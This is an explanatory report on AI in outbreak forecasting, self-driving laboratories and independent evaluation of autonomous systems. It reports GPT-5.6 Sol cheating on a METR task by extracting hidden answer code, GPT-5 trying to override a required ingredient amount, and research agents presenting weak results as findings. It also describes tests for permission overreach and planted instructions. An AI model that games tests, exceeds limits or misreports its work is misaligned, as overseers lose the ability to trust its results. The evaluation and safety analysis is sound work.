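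Having local staff check alerts before teams travel would prevent most of the unnecessary trips. If local staff dismissed 95 of the 100 false alerts and confirmed all nine true ones, the teams would make 14 trips and use 56 team-weeks. The authority could also set a stricter alert threshold. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false alerts to about 10, but the system would usually miss more real outbreaks.

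### Forecasting cases and hospital demand

During an outbreak, hospital managers need to know how many patients to expect. In the United States, research teams submit weekly forecasts to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which combines them into an ensemble forecast. In November, CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026) combined 46 forecasts from 36 groups. The ensemble ranged from 8,300 to 34,400 admissions nationally in the week ending 28 November, a roughly fourfold difference. CDC warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes.

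CDC's COVID-19 forecasts cover 52 states and territories, for the current week and the next three. The weighted interval score measures how accurate forecasts are and how well they represent their uncertainty, with lower scores being better. For an 80% interval, the score is the width of the interval plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If a forecast gives 100 to 140 admissions and 150 people are admitted, it scores 40 + 10 × 10 = 140. A wider forecast of 90 to 160 would score 70. If 120 people had been admitted, the narrower forecast would have scored 40 and the wider one 70. The full measure averages such scores over intervals of different widths and includes the error of the central estimate.

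Google used this score as a target for an AI system that writes forecasting software, described in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025). A language model writes a forecasting program, and the system runs it on past data and scores it. The system then picks a program for the language model to improve, favouring those with high scores but also trying some it has explored less. Scores stop improving after roughly 300 to 1,000 programs. The resulting program, rather than the language model, makes the forecast.

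For the winter of 2024–25, the researchers repeated this search for each forecasting period and chose the best program based on the preceding six weeks. The average score was 25.9, which was 11% better than the CDC ensemble's 29.1 (lower is better). In a smaller comparison covering three forecast dates, 14 of the system's forecasting strategies beat the ensemble. Ten of the 14 each combined two methods that human teams had already submitted.

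Almost all of the 11% improvement came from Google's use of corrected data rather than better forecasting. Hospitals report some admissions late, so the figure for the latest week often changes afterwards. The teams that submitted forecasts during the winter had only the provisional figures, while Google made its forecasts later, using the corrected figures available in May 2025. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure had changed. Google and the ensemble tied where it had changed by 1% or less, but Google's score was 31% better where it had changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week accounted for a fifth of the total improvement.

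Google then took on the harder test of submitting weekly forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV during the 2025–26 season. The forecasts could not draw on corrected figures, which did not exist yet. Google used a revised system that combined several programs. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, report that the new version ranked first for all three diseases.

Google Research (2026) acknowledges that the professor who runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 is a consultant on the project, which is a possible conflict of interest. This matters less than it would in a retrospective study, because CDC (2026) includes Google's model in its published file of flu forecasts, so other researchers can recalculate the scores.

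A model that forecasts well in one season may not do so in the next. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no type of model consistently beat the others, while the CDC ensemble ranked near the top every year. A health authority would do better to add Google's forecasts to the ensemble than to replace the ensemble with them.

Other researchers use a language model to make the forecast itself. PandemicLLM, from Johns Hopkins and Duke universities, receives hospital admissions, virus genome data, population data and the text of public health policies, so it can use information that a numerical model would ignore, such as a newly announced policy. *Human Mobility in Epidemic Modeling* (2025) explains that it predicts a category for each US state's hospitalisation trend, not a number of patients, which a manager would still need when deciding how many beds to staff. *Converging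 infectious disease threats in the post-COVID era* reports that PandemicLLM consistently outperformed the models in CDC's COVID-19 collection one to three weeks ahead. Any such comparison made after the fact needs to be checked for revised data, as Bracher and Funk did for Google.

*EpiEvolve* (2026) presents a forecasting agent designed to adapt when a new variant makes past experience misleading. Its language model stays the same, but after each week's result the agent records its errors and turns recurring patterns into written rules for later forecasts. On COVID-19 hospitalisation trends, this improved average accuracy and helped forecasts recover faster after a new variant arrived.

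The main weakness of forecasting is still that it handles new conditions poorly. AMJ's *Infectious Disease Forecastability and Forecasts* reports that the 2017–18 US flu season had the highest peak in admissions and was also the easiest to forecast, while the periods around the 2009 flu pandemic were harder to forecast than their burden would suggest. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) adds that most epidemic models still cover a single disease and struggle to give quick answers when a new one emerges. Google's results are therefore good evidence that forecasts can help with planning for a normal winter, but much weaker evidence that they can help in the first weeks of a pandemic.

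### Comparing interventions

Officials choosing a policy need to know what would happen under each option, not just a forecast of what will happen. Researchers usually estimate this by simulating artificial people who meet, infect each other and respond to rules.

*Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene et al., 2026) reports on a WHO forum on this topic. During the COVID-19 pandemic, one group simulated different testing strategies and found that frequent rapid tests could reduce transmission more than less frequent laboratory tests, even though rapid tests miss more infections.

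A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a laboratory test never misses an infection, but people take it once a week and wait two days for the result. An infected person learns of the infection after 5.5 days on average. Now suppose people take a rapid test every two days, and each test has a 30% chance of missing the infection. The first test comes after one day on average and missed infections add about 0.9 days, so the infected person finds out after about 1.9 days and has far less time to infect others.

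Some groups now use language models to simulate people's behavior in an epidemic, so that a health authority could test the effects of a school closure or a reopening date. As with the simulated traders in a financial stress test, it is uncertain whether the simulated people behave like real ones. WHO has its own prototype, a Decision Support Pandemic Simulator, which it planned to show for the first time in October 2025, according to WHO's *Launch of EIOS v.2 and the Pandemic Simulator Prototype* (2025).

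AI agents can also carry out a whole modelling study. In *EpidemIQs* (2025), a group of agents reviews the literature, builds and runs a simulation, and writes the paper, at an average cost of about $1.57. At that price, an official could order a hundred studies with different assumptions for less than $160 and see which conclusions hold under all of them. But the studies might all share a mistake that somebody would have to find.

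Simulations of policies are also harder to test than forecasts. A four-week forecast of admissions can be checked against the actual number four weeks later, but if a government closes its schools, nobody can observe how many people would have fallen ill had the schools stayed open. Speakers at the WHO forum suggested using real interventions as natural experiments, for instance by comparing similar regions that adopted different measures. Until simulations pass such tests, officials can use them to learn which assumptions matter, but should be wary of their precise numbers.

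### Planning stocks and staff

Suppose a hospital's forecast for next week centres on 100 admissions, with a one in ten chance of more than 150. The managers think being a bed short does nine times as much harm as having a bed idle. They should therefore staff 150 beds, the point at which the chance of needing another falls to one in ten. If the forecast is overconfident and the real chance of exceeding 150 is three in ten, the hospital will run short three times as often as it planned.

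The AI model can supply the probabilities, but choosing the figure of nine requires a judgement about patients and money. That judgement is harder when two hospitals need the same nurses.

Kraemer and colleagues describe a team that worked with the Virginia Department of Health during the COVID-19 pandemic. The team used data on people's movements and vaccine uptake to build dashboards that officials could use to choose vaccination sites and plan reopening. It also estimated vaccine uptake from search trends one to two weeks before official reports. In India, other researchers have simulated how to deliver maternal health care and HIV prevention with too few staff and poor transport.

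There is less evidence that such plans improve results. In TechRadar's *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak*, a senior official at Abu Dhabi's health department writes that the department started vaccinating sooner because AI pointed to an early flu season. This is the department's own account of its success. A proper test would compare shortages, wasted supplies and the number of patients who went without care in similar districts that did and did not use the system's advice.

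Poorer countries may gain less from AI models. Models trained mostly on data from rich countries can be unreliable where records are sparse, and many models need a good internet connection. Kraemer and colleagues suggest that simpler models that work offline may do more good in poorer countries.

### Should a system act on its own advice?

A forecast of 150 hospital admissions is advice, but software could easily act on it by cancelling operations to free beds, which would affect patients even if the forecast were wrong. A program that predicts a shortage of antiviral drugs could also send the last reserves to one city if it had a credential for the ordering system.

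In the systems described above, people take this step. BEACON's staff verify each signal, Chinese health workers investigate each automatic warning, and Virginia's officials could accept or ignore the dashboards' suggestions. Even EpiGuard, which its developers call autonomous, stops after producing a risk level and a report.

Supporters of automatic responses argue that they are faster. If infections double every three and a half days, waiting a week for a committee to meet means four times as many infected people. An automatic system also works at night and on holidays, and outside pressure can't delay a closure until after a festival. However, much of the delay comes earlier, during testing and reporting, and automating the final decision would not shorten it. And if an alert arrives five weeks ahead, as it did on average for winter illnesses in the United States, a two-day check would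 use little of that time.

One argument for keeping decisions with officials is that closing a market protects some people at the expense of others' income, and data can't settle how to weigh the two. Another is that citizens can question a minister, challenge the decision in court or vote the government out. Officials may also have information that the model lacks, such as that a sudden rise in cases is a backlog of reports from a holiday. Speakers at the WHO forum wanted AI to complement human judgement, and worried that opaque models would undermine trust in an emergency.

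Human approval does little good, though, if it becomes a formality. Officials may start dismissing every alert if they see 11 false ones for every true one, or they may approve everything because they fear blame for missing an outbreak.

It seems sensible to divide the decisions by how much harm a mistake would do. An AI system could automatically order extra laboratory tests, notify the duty doctor, or hold some stock for 24 hours while somebody checks, because the authority can easily cope with 100 such mistakes a year. Accountable officials should decide on restrictions and on moving scarce supplies.

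Officials can also make some decisions in advance. For example, they could allow a system to send up to 500 test kits to any district where confirmed cases pass a set number. Officials remain responsible for the rule, and the system can still respond immediately. This works best for familiar diseases. For a new disease, nobody yet knows where to set the threshold, so officials would have to decide as the first cases arrive.

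## How far can AI systems run scientific experiments on their own?

An automated laboratory runs experiments in a cycle. A model proposes an experiment, software translates it into machine instructions, robots carry them out, and instruments measure the results. The model then uses the results to propose the next experiment. Researchers call such a laboratory autonomous or self-driving, although people still prepare the materials, fix faults and often judge the results.

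The attraction of automated laboratories is their speed. Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, told Helix (2026), a Northwestern University publication, that a chemist may produce only one or two materials in five years. An automated laboratory can try many recipes a day and run overnight.

In December 2023, chemists at Carnegie Mellon University published Coscientist, an early attempt to let a language model plan and run experiments. It connected GPT-4 to web search, equipment manuals and a robot that dispenses liquids. When asked in plain English to carry out two standard chemical reactions, the model looked up suitable conditions, chose from the available ingredients and wrote the robot's program. It got one command wrong, then consulted the manual and corrected it. The reactions produced the intended compounds, though a person had to move the plates between machines. *GPT-Lab* (2023),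 a similar project, reports that its model often gave inaccurate answers. Its developers had to add software that checked the answers and tried again, which raised the cost.

### What people still do

In a larger project, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran the project with OpenAI (*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*). They wanted to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a tube using the contents of broken-up bacteria instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much there is by its brightness.

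| Stage | What the system did | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | GPT-5 designed plates of 384 tiny wells, with 78 recipes in four wells each | Set the goal, listed the permitted ingredients and bought some that GPT-5 suggested |
| Translation | Software checked each design and turned it into machine instructions | Wrote the check and every machine protocol |
| Execution | Robotic arms moved plates between instruments that dispensed, mixed and incubated | Prepared, loaded and unloaded materials |
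| Measurement | An instrument read the brightness of each well | Made the reference protein and retested the best recipes by hand in larger tubes |
| Interpretation | GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next plates | Corrected faults, improved the procedure and checked GPT-5's conclusions |

The project ran six rounds in six months and tested nearly 30,000 recipes on 480 plates. People did more of the work in the last row than the word "autonomous" suggests. According to GPT-5's early notebook entries, wells with the same recipe could vary by more than 40%. Ginkgo's staff tested the solutions by hand and changed several so the robots could dispense them accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%.

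Two of the 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 tried to override the required amount of a basic ingredient to make room for others, and the wells received too much liquid. Staff then tightened the check. In the other, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so the wells contained two sugars and almost nothing else they needed. This error rate is for the model and the check combined. The researchers expected some designs to fail the check, so they asked GPT-5 for twice as many as they needed.

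### How much did GPT-5 contribute?

The best recipe made protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 of the best published recipe. It did so by getting more protein out of a cheaper mixture:

published recipe: $1,676 per litre ÷ 2.4 grams per litre = $698 per gram

GPT-5's recipe: $1,283 per litre ÷ 3.04 grams per litre = $422 per gram

Most of the saving per litre came from Ginkgo's procedure, which used smaller, fixed amounts of bacterial extract and DNA. Those two ingredients account for over 90% of the cost of the published recipe. GPT-5 chose the other ingredients, and their cost fell from about $144 to $79 per litre on the paper's figures. That reduction is roughly a sixth of the $393 saved.

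The recipe also had to produce more protein from less extract and DNA, and GPT-5 may have contributed more here. But after the third round, staff improved the extract and changed the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper that described the rival recipe. Performance jumped in the next round, but it's hard to say why because all of this changed at once. The figures for the rival recipe come from another team's laboratory. Running that recipe at Ginkgo with the same extract and DNA would show how much GPT-5's choice of ingredients added. Giving a conventional optimisation program the same number of plates would also help.

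The recipes do not suit every protein. When the researchers tried one recipe on 12 other proteins, a standard test showed clearly visible amounts of six, and a more sensitive test detected nine. Still, GPT-5 designed hundreds of plates that robots could run and that produced useful data, a big advance over the systems of 2023.

### The dispute over A-Lab

At Ginkgo, a brighter well meant more protein, so the results were fairly easy to judge. The measurements at Berkeley's A-Lab were harder to interpret. Its robots mixed and heated powders to make inorganic compounds that computer calculations had predicted. Software proposed recipes from earlier scientific papers and tried others when the yield was low. To identify each product, the laboratory used X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays gives evidence of how the atoms are arranged, and more software interpreted the pattern.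 Chemistry World reports that A-Lab ran 21 experiments a day for 17 days and claimed 41 new compounds from 58 attempts, a success rate of 71%.

Soon after *Nature* published the work in November 2023, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, questioned the analysis. He and Leslie Schoop of Princeton University then examined the products with several co-authors. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), they argued that automated analysis of diffraction patterns was not yet reliable. They also criticised the predictions for giving each element its own position in the crystal. In real materials, different elements often share positions, and the result may be a material chemists already know. They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials, and 404 Media quotes this conclusion in *Google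 says it discovered millions of new materials with AI*.

Gerbrand Ceder, whose group built A-Lab, conceded that a person could analyse the diffraction data better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. His team later reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues confirmed 36 successes and found four inconclusive. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, leaving 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science.

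The critics therefore seem right that the paper did not establish any discoveries. A-Lab did make most of its target compounds, if we accept the reanalysis, which came from the original team but went through peer review. Its robots were more dependable than the software that interpreted their products, and it took specialists to find the problem.

### Research without a fixed target

Ginkgo's system was given a number to improve and A-Lab a list of compounds to make, but much of research is deciding what would answer a question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this in AI research, where an agent can run every experiment on a computer. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look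 up the answers. The researchers who wrote the papers had spent months on the same questions and could judge the results.

Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model credit, additional computing power for experiments and open internet access. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

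The two agents had proposed directions close to those of the original authors, but they dismissed them after trying them on small or artificial datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and had spent less than half of their credit when they finished. They also had other AI systems review their drafts. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and many raised the same problems the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

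The researchers repeated one of the tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness, and saw nearly all the same problems. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. These biases probably didn't decide the outcome, because the scores were so low. The result may soon be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models.

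Models can contribute more when experts stay in charge of the question. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes a case in which scientists studying immune cells for cancer treatment gave GPT-5 Pro their experimental data. It suggested an explanation they had missed and experiments to test it, and they compared its contribution to a co-investigator's. But the scientists had chosen the data and knew enough to recognise a good explanation, and people rather than the model ran the experiments.

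### Three ways an experiment can go wrong

The failures so far have wasted materials or misled readers. An automated laboratory could also hurt people in two quite different ways.

| Failure | Example | What could catch it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong conclusion | Software reports a known material as new | Repeated experiments and a second analysis by specialists |
| Physical accident | A robot heats a sealed container | Temperature limits, sensors and an emergency stop |
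| Hazardous experiment carried out correctly | A laboratory makes a dangerous substance exactly as designed | Limits on materials, procedures and orders, and human approval |

In the last case, every instrument would show a normal run because nothing had malfunctioned. More capable models should make wrong conclusions and accidents less common, but they could make this danger worse, because the same planning skill can be used for dangerous experiments. A record of accurate, accident-free work therefore does not prove that a laboratory's agent will run only acceptable experiments.

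### Can models recognise laboratory hazards?

LabSafety Bench, a benchmark from the University of Notre Dame and IBM, mainly tests knowledge that helps prevent accidents. Some questions are multiple-choice and cover safety rules. Others describe a laboratory situation and ask the model to list the hazards or predict the result of a particular action. None of the 19 models its developers tested scored above 70% at identifying hazards. Gaulin reports in *New AI Safety Benchmarking Reveals Major Risks in Experimental Decision-Making* that many leading models also struggled to assess risks and predict unsafe outcomes.

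Those models are now old, and the best evidence on newer ones comes from other tests. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures from a robot's cameras at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood. Each model answered multiple-choice questions, then had to find the hazards and plan safe actions without a list of options.

| | Multiple-choice score | Safety score without options |
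| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | 92.0 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 |

GPT-5.2 did clearly better than the older GPT-4o but far worse than people. The gap between the columns also matters, because a multiple-choice test would have made these models look much safer than they were, and a robot in a laboratory doesn't get four answers to choose from.

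*LabOPBench*, a test from October 2026, includes 21 questions on experimental safety. GPT-5.5 did best of the eight models, but the higher of its two reported scores was only 50.8%. With so few questions, a difference of a few points between models means little, though none came close to a reliable score.

Models seem to do much better when a person describes the problem in words. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments, and that laboratories have shown that model-written protocols are feasible. These findings are compatible with the low safety scores, because a model could correctly explain why an experiment failed and still overlook a container too close to a heater.

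Better scores would not show that a laboratory is safe. *BEAKER* (2026), which tests models for self-driving chemical laboratories, warns against using the test to certify a model for autonomous work or to replace human supervision. A test of the model alone also leaves out the rest of the laboratory. A model that misses half of the hazards might do little harm if the machines accept only a few harmless procedures, while a model that misses 5% could be dangerous if they accept any procedure.

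### Limits a laboratory can enforce

The simplest limit is a list of approved materials and procedures. In Ginkgo's project, for example, staff wrote all the machine protocols, and GPT-5 could decide only which listed ingredients went into each well and in what amounts. A check rejected unavailable ingredients and volumes outside the permitted range, to make sure that the designs were valid and the machines could run them. A safety check would also need rules on which materials the robots must keep apart.

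From the fourth round, GPT-5 had access to the checking program itself, so it could correct a design before submitting it. A laboratory that relies on such a check for safety should still run the final check on a copy that the agent cannot change.

Caps on temperature and quantity belong in equipment that the agent cannot alter, like the speed limit in the pumping station's controller. Quantity caps also need to cover repeated experiments. With a limit of 20 microlitres per well, a full plate of 384 wells holds about 7.7 millilitres, and 480 such plates hold 3.7 litres. The laboratory should therefore also cap the total an agent makes or uses over a week or month, and count material left over from earlier runs.

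An agent restricted to materials listed in the storeroom could get around that limit if it can buy others. The safest arrangement is to give it no purchasing credential, so that it can suggest materials but a person has to order them. Ginkgo's staff ordered the more than 20 extra ingredients that GPT-5 proposed. If the laboratory lets an agent buy routine supplies, its purchasing software should accept only approved products and suppliers, and should add up orders across projects so that the agent can't stay under a limit by splitting one large order into several small ones.

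DNA orders need a separate check because a harmless-looking vial can contain the instructions for something dangerous. Many suppliers compare orders with sequences of concern and verify the customer's identity. But a laboratory that makes its own DNA, as Ginkgo did for this project, doesn't go through a supplier's check, so it needs an equivalent one on its own machines. The laboratory should send any match to a specialist, and the agent should not be able to clear it.

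The software can hold instructions for hazardous steps until a qualified person releases them. The four risk tiers used in tests by Sun and colleagues could help to identify these steps. A robot may do harmless tasks alone, must verify or correct its work when the risk is low, must stop and alert somebody when the risk is moderate, and must refuse the most dangerous tasks. Current models often misjudge hazards, so the laboratory would have to assign the tiers itself, by material and procedure.

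The person approving a step should see the whole procedure, because a dangerous experiment can consist of steps that each look harmless. Approval should also apply to one exact version. If the agent later changes an ingredient or an amount, the software should require new approval.

### Do the checks cost too much time?

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of the life sciences, and that autonomous laboratories remove it. If so, waiting for a person could eliminate much of the benefit. Automatically checking a design against a list adds little delay, because software can do it in a moment, whereas Ginkgo's reactions usually had to incubate for 20 hours.

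Human review adds time, but how much depends on where it happens. The last three rounds at Ginkgo took about two months, or roughly 20 days each, so a full day of review between rounds would have added about 5%. Spending 15 minutes reviewing each of the 480 plates would have taken 120 hours and caught at most the two flawed plates, which mainly wasted some materials. For harmless experiments like these, it makes more sense to let the occasional plate fail than to review every one.

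Having a specialist check A-Lab's conclusions, however, would have been well worth the time to avoid announcing discoveries that the evidence did not support. A specialist who spent half a day on each of the 41 claimed successes would have needed about 20 working days, slightly longer than the robots' entire run. The robots could have kept working in the meantime, although any experiments that built on a mistaken result would have been wasted.

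Approval of hazardous steps is the hardest part to speed up, because work stops until somebody answers. An agent that reaches such a step at 3 a.m. may have to wait until morning, and some mixtures are not safe to leave that long. The laboratory can avoid this by asking for approval before the experiment begins, while the ingredients are still separate. If an experiment has to pause halfway, its protocol should specify how to make the mixture safe to leave, for example by cooling and diluting it.

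The approved list can also exclude whatever would have worked best. Several ingredients that GPT-5 suggested ended up in the project's top recipes, and it could use them only because Ginkgo extended the list. A laboratory could review requests for new ingredients every week, and quickly approve any ingredient that its safety staff already know to be harmless in combination with everything else on the list.

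## What must an independent evaluation show before a system acts alone?

An independent evaluator first has to decide which parts of a system to test, and whether to test them together. Two of Ginkgo's 480 plates had fundamental flaws because GPT-5 made a mistake and the software that checked its designs missed it. A test of GPT-5 alone would probably have found a higher error rate, since the software could catch other bad designs, while a test of only the software would not have shown how often GPT-5 made mistakes.

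### Testing a model and testing a system

An evaluator can test a model by giving it questions or tasks and scoring its output, but testing a deployed system also requires the harness, tools, credentials, live data, operators and enforced limits. For example, a model that runs a pumping station and never requests more than the permitted speed can still flood a street if a broken sensor shows a full reservoir as empty.

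In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole by testing a part. They point out that safe components can add up to an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still contribute to harm when a harness chains many tool calls together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk from a worrying model low. They also warn of configuration drift, where somebody enables a tool or relaxes a filter after the evaluation, so the results no longer describe the system in use.

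An evaluation report should list the model version, instructions, tools, credentials, data sources, limits and staffing. The approval should lapse when any of these changes in a way that could affect safety.

Testing whole systems is harder than testing models. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a system to several interacting agents. But a utility's evaluator has much less to test than a developer's, because the station has only three pumps and a short list of commands, while a developer must consider everything its customers might do with the model.

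If a utility relies on operators to catch the system's mistakes, the evaluator has to test the operators too. One way is to mix 20 wrong commands in with 400 ordinary ones during a normal shift. If the operator approves 15 of the 20, human approval stops only a quarter of the errors.

### Five things to establish

| What to establish | Test at the pumping station | Result that should prevent approval |
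| --- | --- | --- |
| Task reliability | Replay a year of water demand and count how often the reservoir leaves its 60–80% range | More failures than the limit set beforehand |
| Severity of errors | Estimate the damage that each error would have caused | An error that could burst a main and that no other control would stop |
| Staying within permissions | In a simulator, make it possible and useful to open the forbidden relief valve | The agent opens the valve or tries to |
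| Behaviour under faults and attack | Freeze a sensor, delay the data, hide instructions in a maintenance note | The agent trusts the frozen sensor or follows the note |
| Safe stopping | Use the off-switch at awkward moments, such as while commands wait in a queue | A queued command still runs, or the pumps stay at an unsafe speed |

A good result in one row cannot make up for a bad one in another. Suppose one agent gets 1 command in 100 wrong, and each mistake wastes $100 of electricity. Another gets only 1 in 10,000 wrong, but each mistake bursts a main and costs $2 million. The first agent's mistakes cost an average of $1 per command and the second's cost $200, even though the second agent makes mistakes a hundred times less often.

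The evaluator should count every attempt by the system to exceed its permissions, including those that fail. If the system tries to open the relief valve and the controller blocks the command, the utility still needs to know about the attempt, because a misconfigured controller may one day let the same command through.

The evaluator should test stopping separately, because cutting off the agent leaves each pump at the last speed the agent set. The test should measure how long the station takes to reach a state it can safely hold with nobody in charge, including when the harness has crashed or the network is down.

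The evaluator should set all the pass marks before testing starts. Otherwise a utility that has already paid for the system will be tempted to accept 12 failures. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute says it also aims to define in advance which results would put a model above a threshold for dangerous capabilities. It runs automated tests first and brings in experts for several weeks if the results are concerning. When it published the paper, it did not know how often the automated tests would miss a problem that the experts would have found.

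The institute wrote this before February 2025, and considered the science too new for an evaluation to certify a system as safe. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR much the same in September 2026. The science looks more adequate for evaluating a narrow system with enforced limits, because the evaluator has less to predict.

### Why a capability score is not enough

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, publishes one of the best-known measures of what agents can do. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has an AI agent attempt each task six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. This horizon measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, so it does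 not show how long an agent can safely work alone.

METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and put its 50% horizon at at least 16 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary source, reports an 80% horizon of only 3 hours 6 minutes. The gap was proportionally wider for the older Claude Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

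Even an 80% success rate means failing one task in five, which no utility would accept from a pump controller. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80%, would reach 99% at about four minutes and 99.99% at about one second. These extrapolations go far beyond what the data can support, but they illustrate how little a 16-hour horizon reveals about whether a system is reliable enough to act alone.

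METR's own caveats point the same way:

- Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR (2026) had 228 tasks in its January update, and only 31 of them took people eight hours or longer.
- The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ widely between fields.
- Each task is self-contained and has a clear, automatic score. Agents do worse on messier work.
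- The people who set the times knew little about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire two hours. An experienced employee might need much less.

In a June 2026 measurement, METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust.

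If an agent breaks a task's rules to get a better score, a utility should care more about that than about which horizon estimate is right. The agent may be very capable, but its owner has less reason to trust it with a credential. A low capability score can be a good reason to reject a system, but a high one only means that the other tests are worth doing.

### How many failure-free trials are enough?

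Suppose an evaluator runs n trials and the system never fails. Its true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the chance of a perfect record is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

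p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure-free trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Average failures at that rate, with 1,000 actions a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 a day |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 a day |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 every ten days |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 every hundred days |

If a system takes 1,000 actions a day, 30,000 trials without a failure still leave open the possibility that it fails every ten days. To show that it fails less than once a decade, an evaluator would need about 11 million trials without a failure.

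The rule can also reject systems that meet the requirement. A system that fails on average once in 30,000 actions has a third of the failure rate allowed by a requirement of 1 in 10,000, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. If the evaluator allows one failure, the upper bound becomes about 4.7/n and the test needs about 47,000 trials. The evaluator must choose between these tests before starting. If the developer fixes the fault that caused a failure, the count should restart, because the repair may have introduced another fault.

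Running this many trials is often feasible when each action is short. If a simulated pump command takes ten seconds, a single simulator can run 30,000 of them in three and a half days. By contrast, a METR evaluation of long tasks has about 1,000 runs and typically takes at least one to two weeks. For short actions, making the trials independent and realistic is harder than running enough of them.

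### When the trials resemble each other

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined whether testing can prove that critical software meets requirements such as one failure in a billion hours, which aircraft designers set for some flight controls. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, far longer than anyone can test. They argued that evidence from good engineering practice, earlier products or backup versions of the software could not make up for the missing testing either, partly because different versions can fail on the same inputs.

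They also point out that if we know only that a system has run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. A month without failures at the pumping station would be weak grounds for leaving the agent alone for a year.

Even this modest conclusion requires tests that resemble real use. Suppose the 30,000 trials consist of 300 situations, each repeated 100 times. If the agent always handles a given situation the same way, the evaluator has really run only 300 trials, and the upper bound is 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 10,000.

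Real agents are somewhere in between. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours and found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating the same task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

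Here m is the number of repeats of each situation and r is the correlation between repeats, from 0 to 1. With 100 repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 30,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 1,440 independent trials, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 480.

A test may also miss failures that occur only in rare conditions. Suppose the agent always fails when two sensors disagree, which happens once in 20,000 commands. A test of 30,000 ordinary commands would include 1.5 such cases on average, with a 22% chance of including none. Evaluators could test this condition more efficiently by making the sensors disagree on purpose. If the agent passes 300 independent trials with disagreeing sensors, its failure rate in that condition is probably below 1 in 100, so the condition adds less than 1 failure in 2 million commands.

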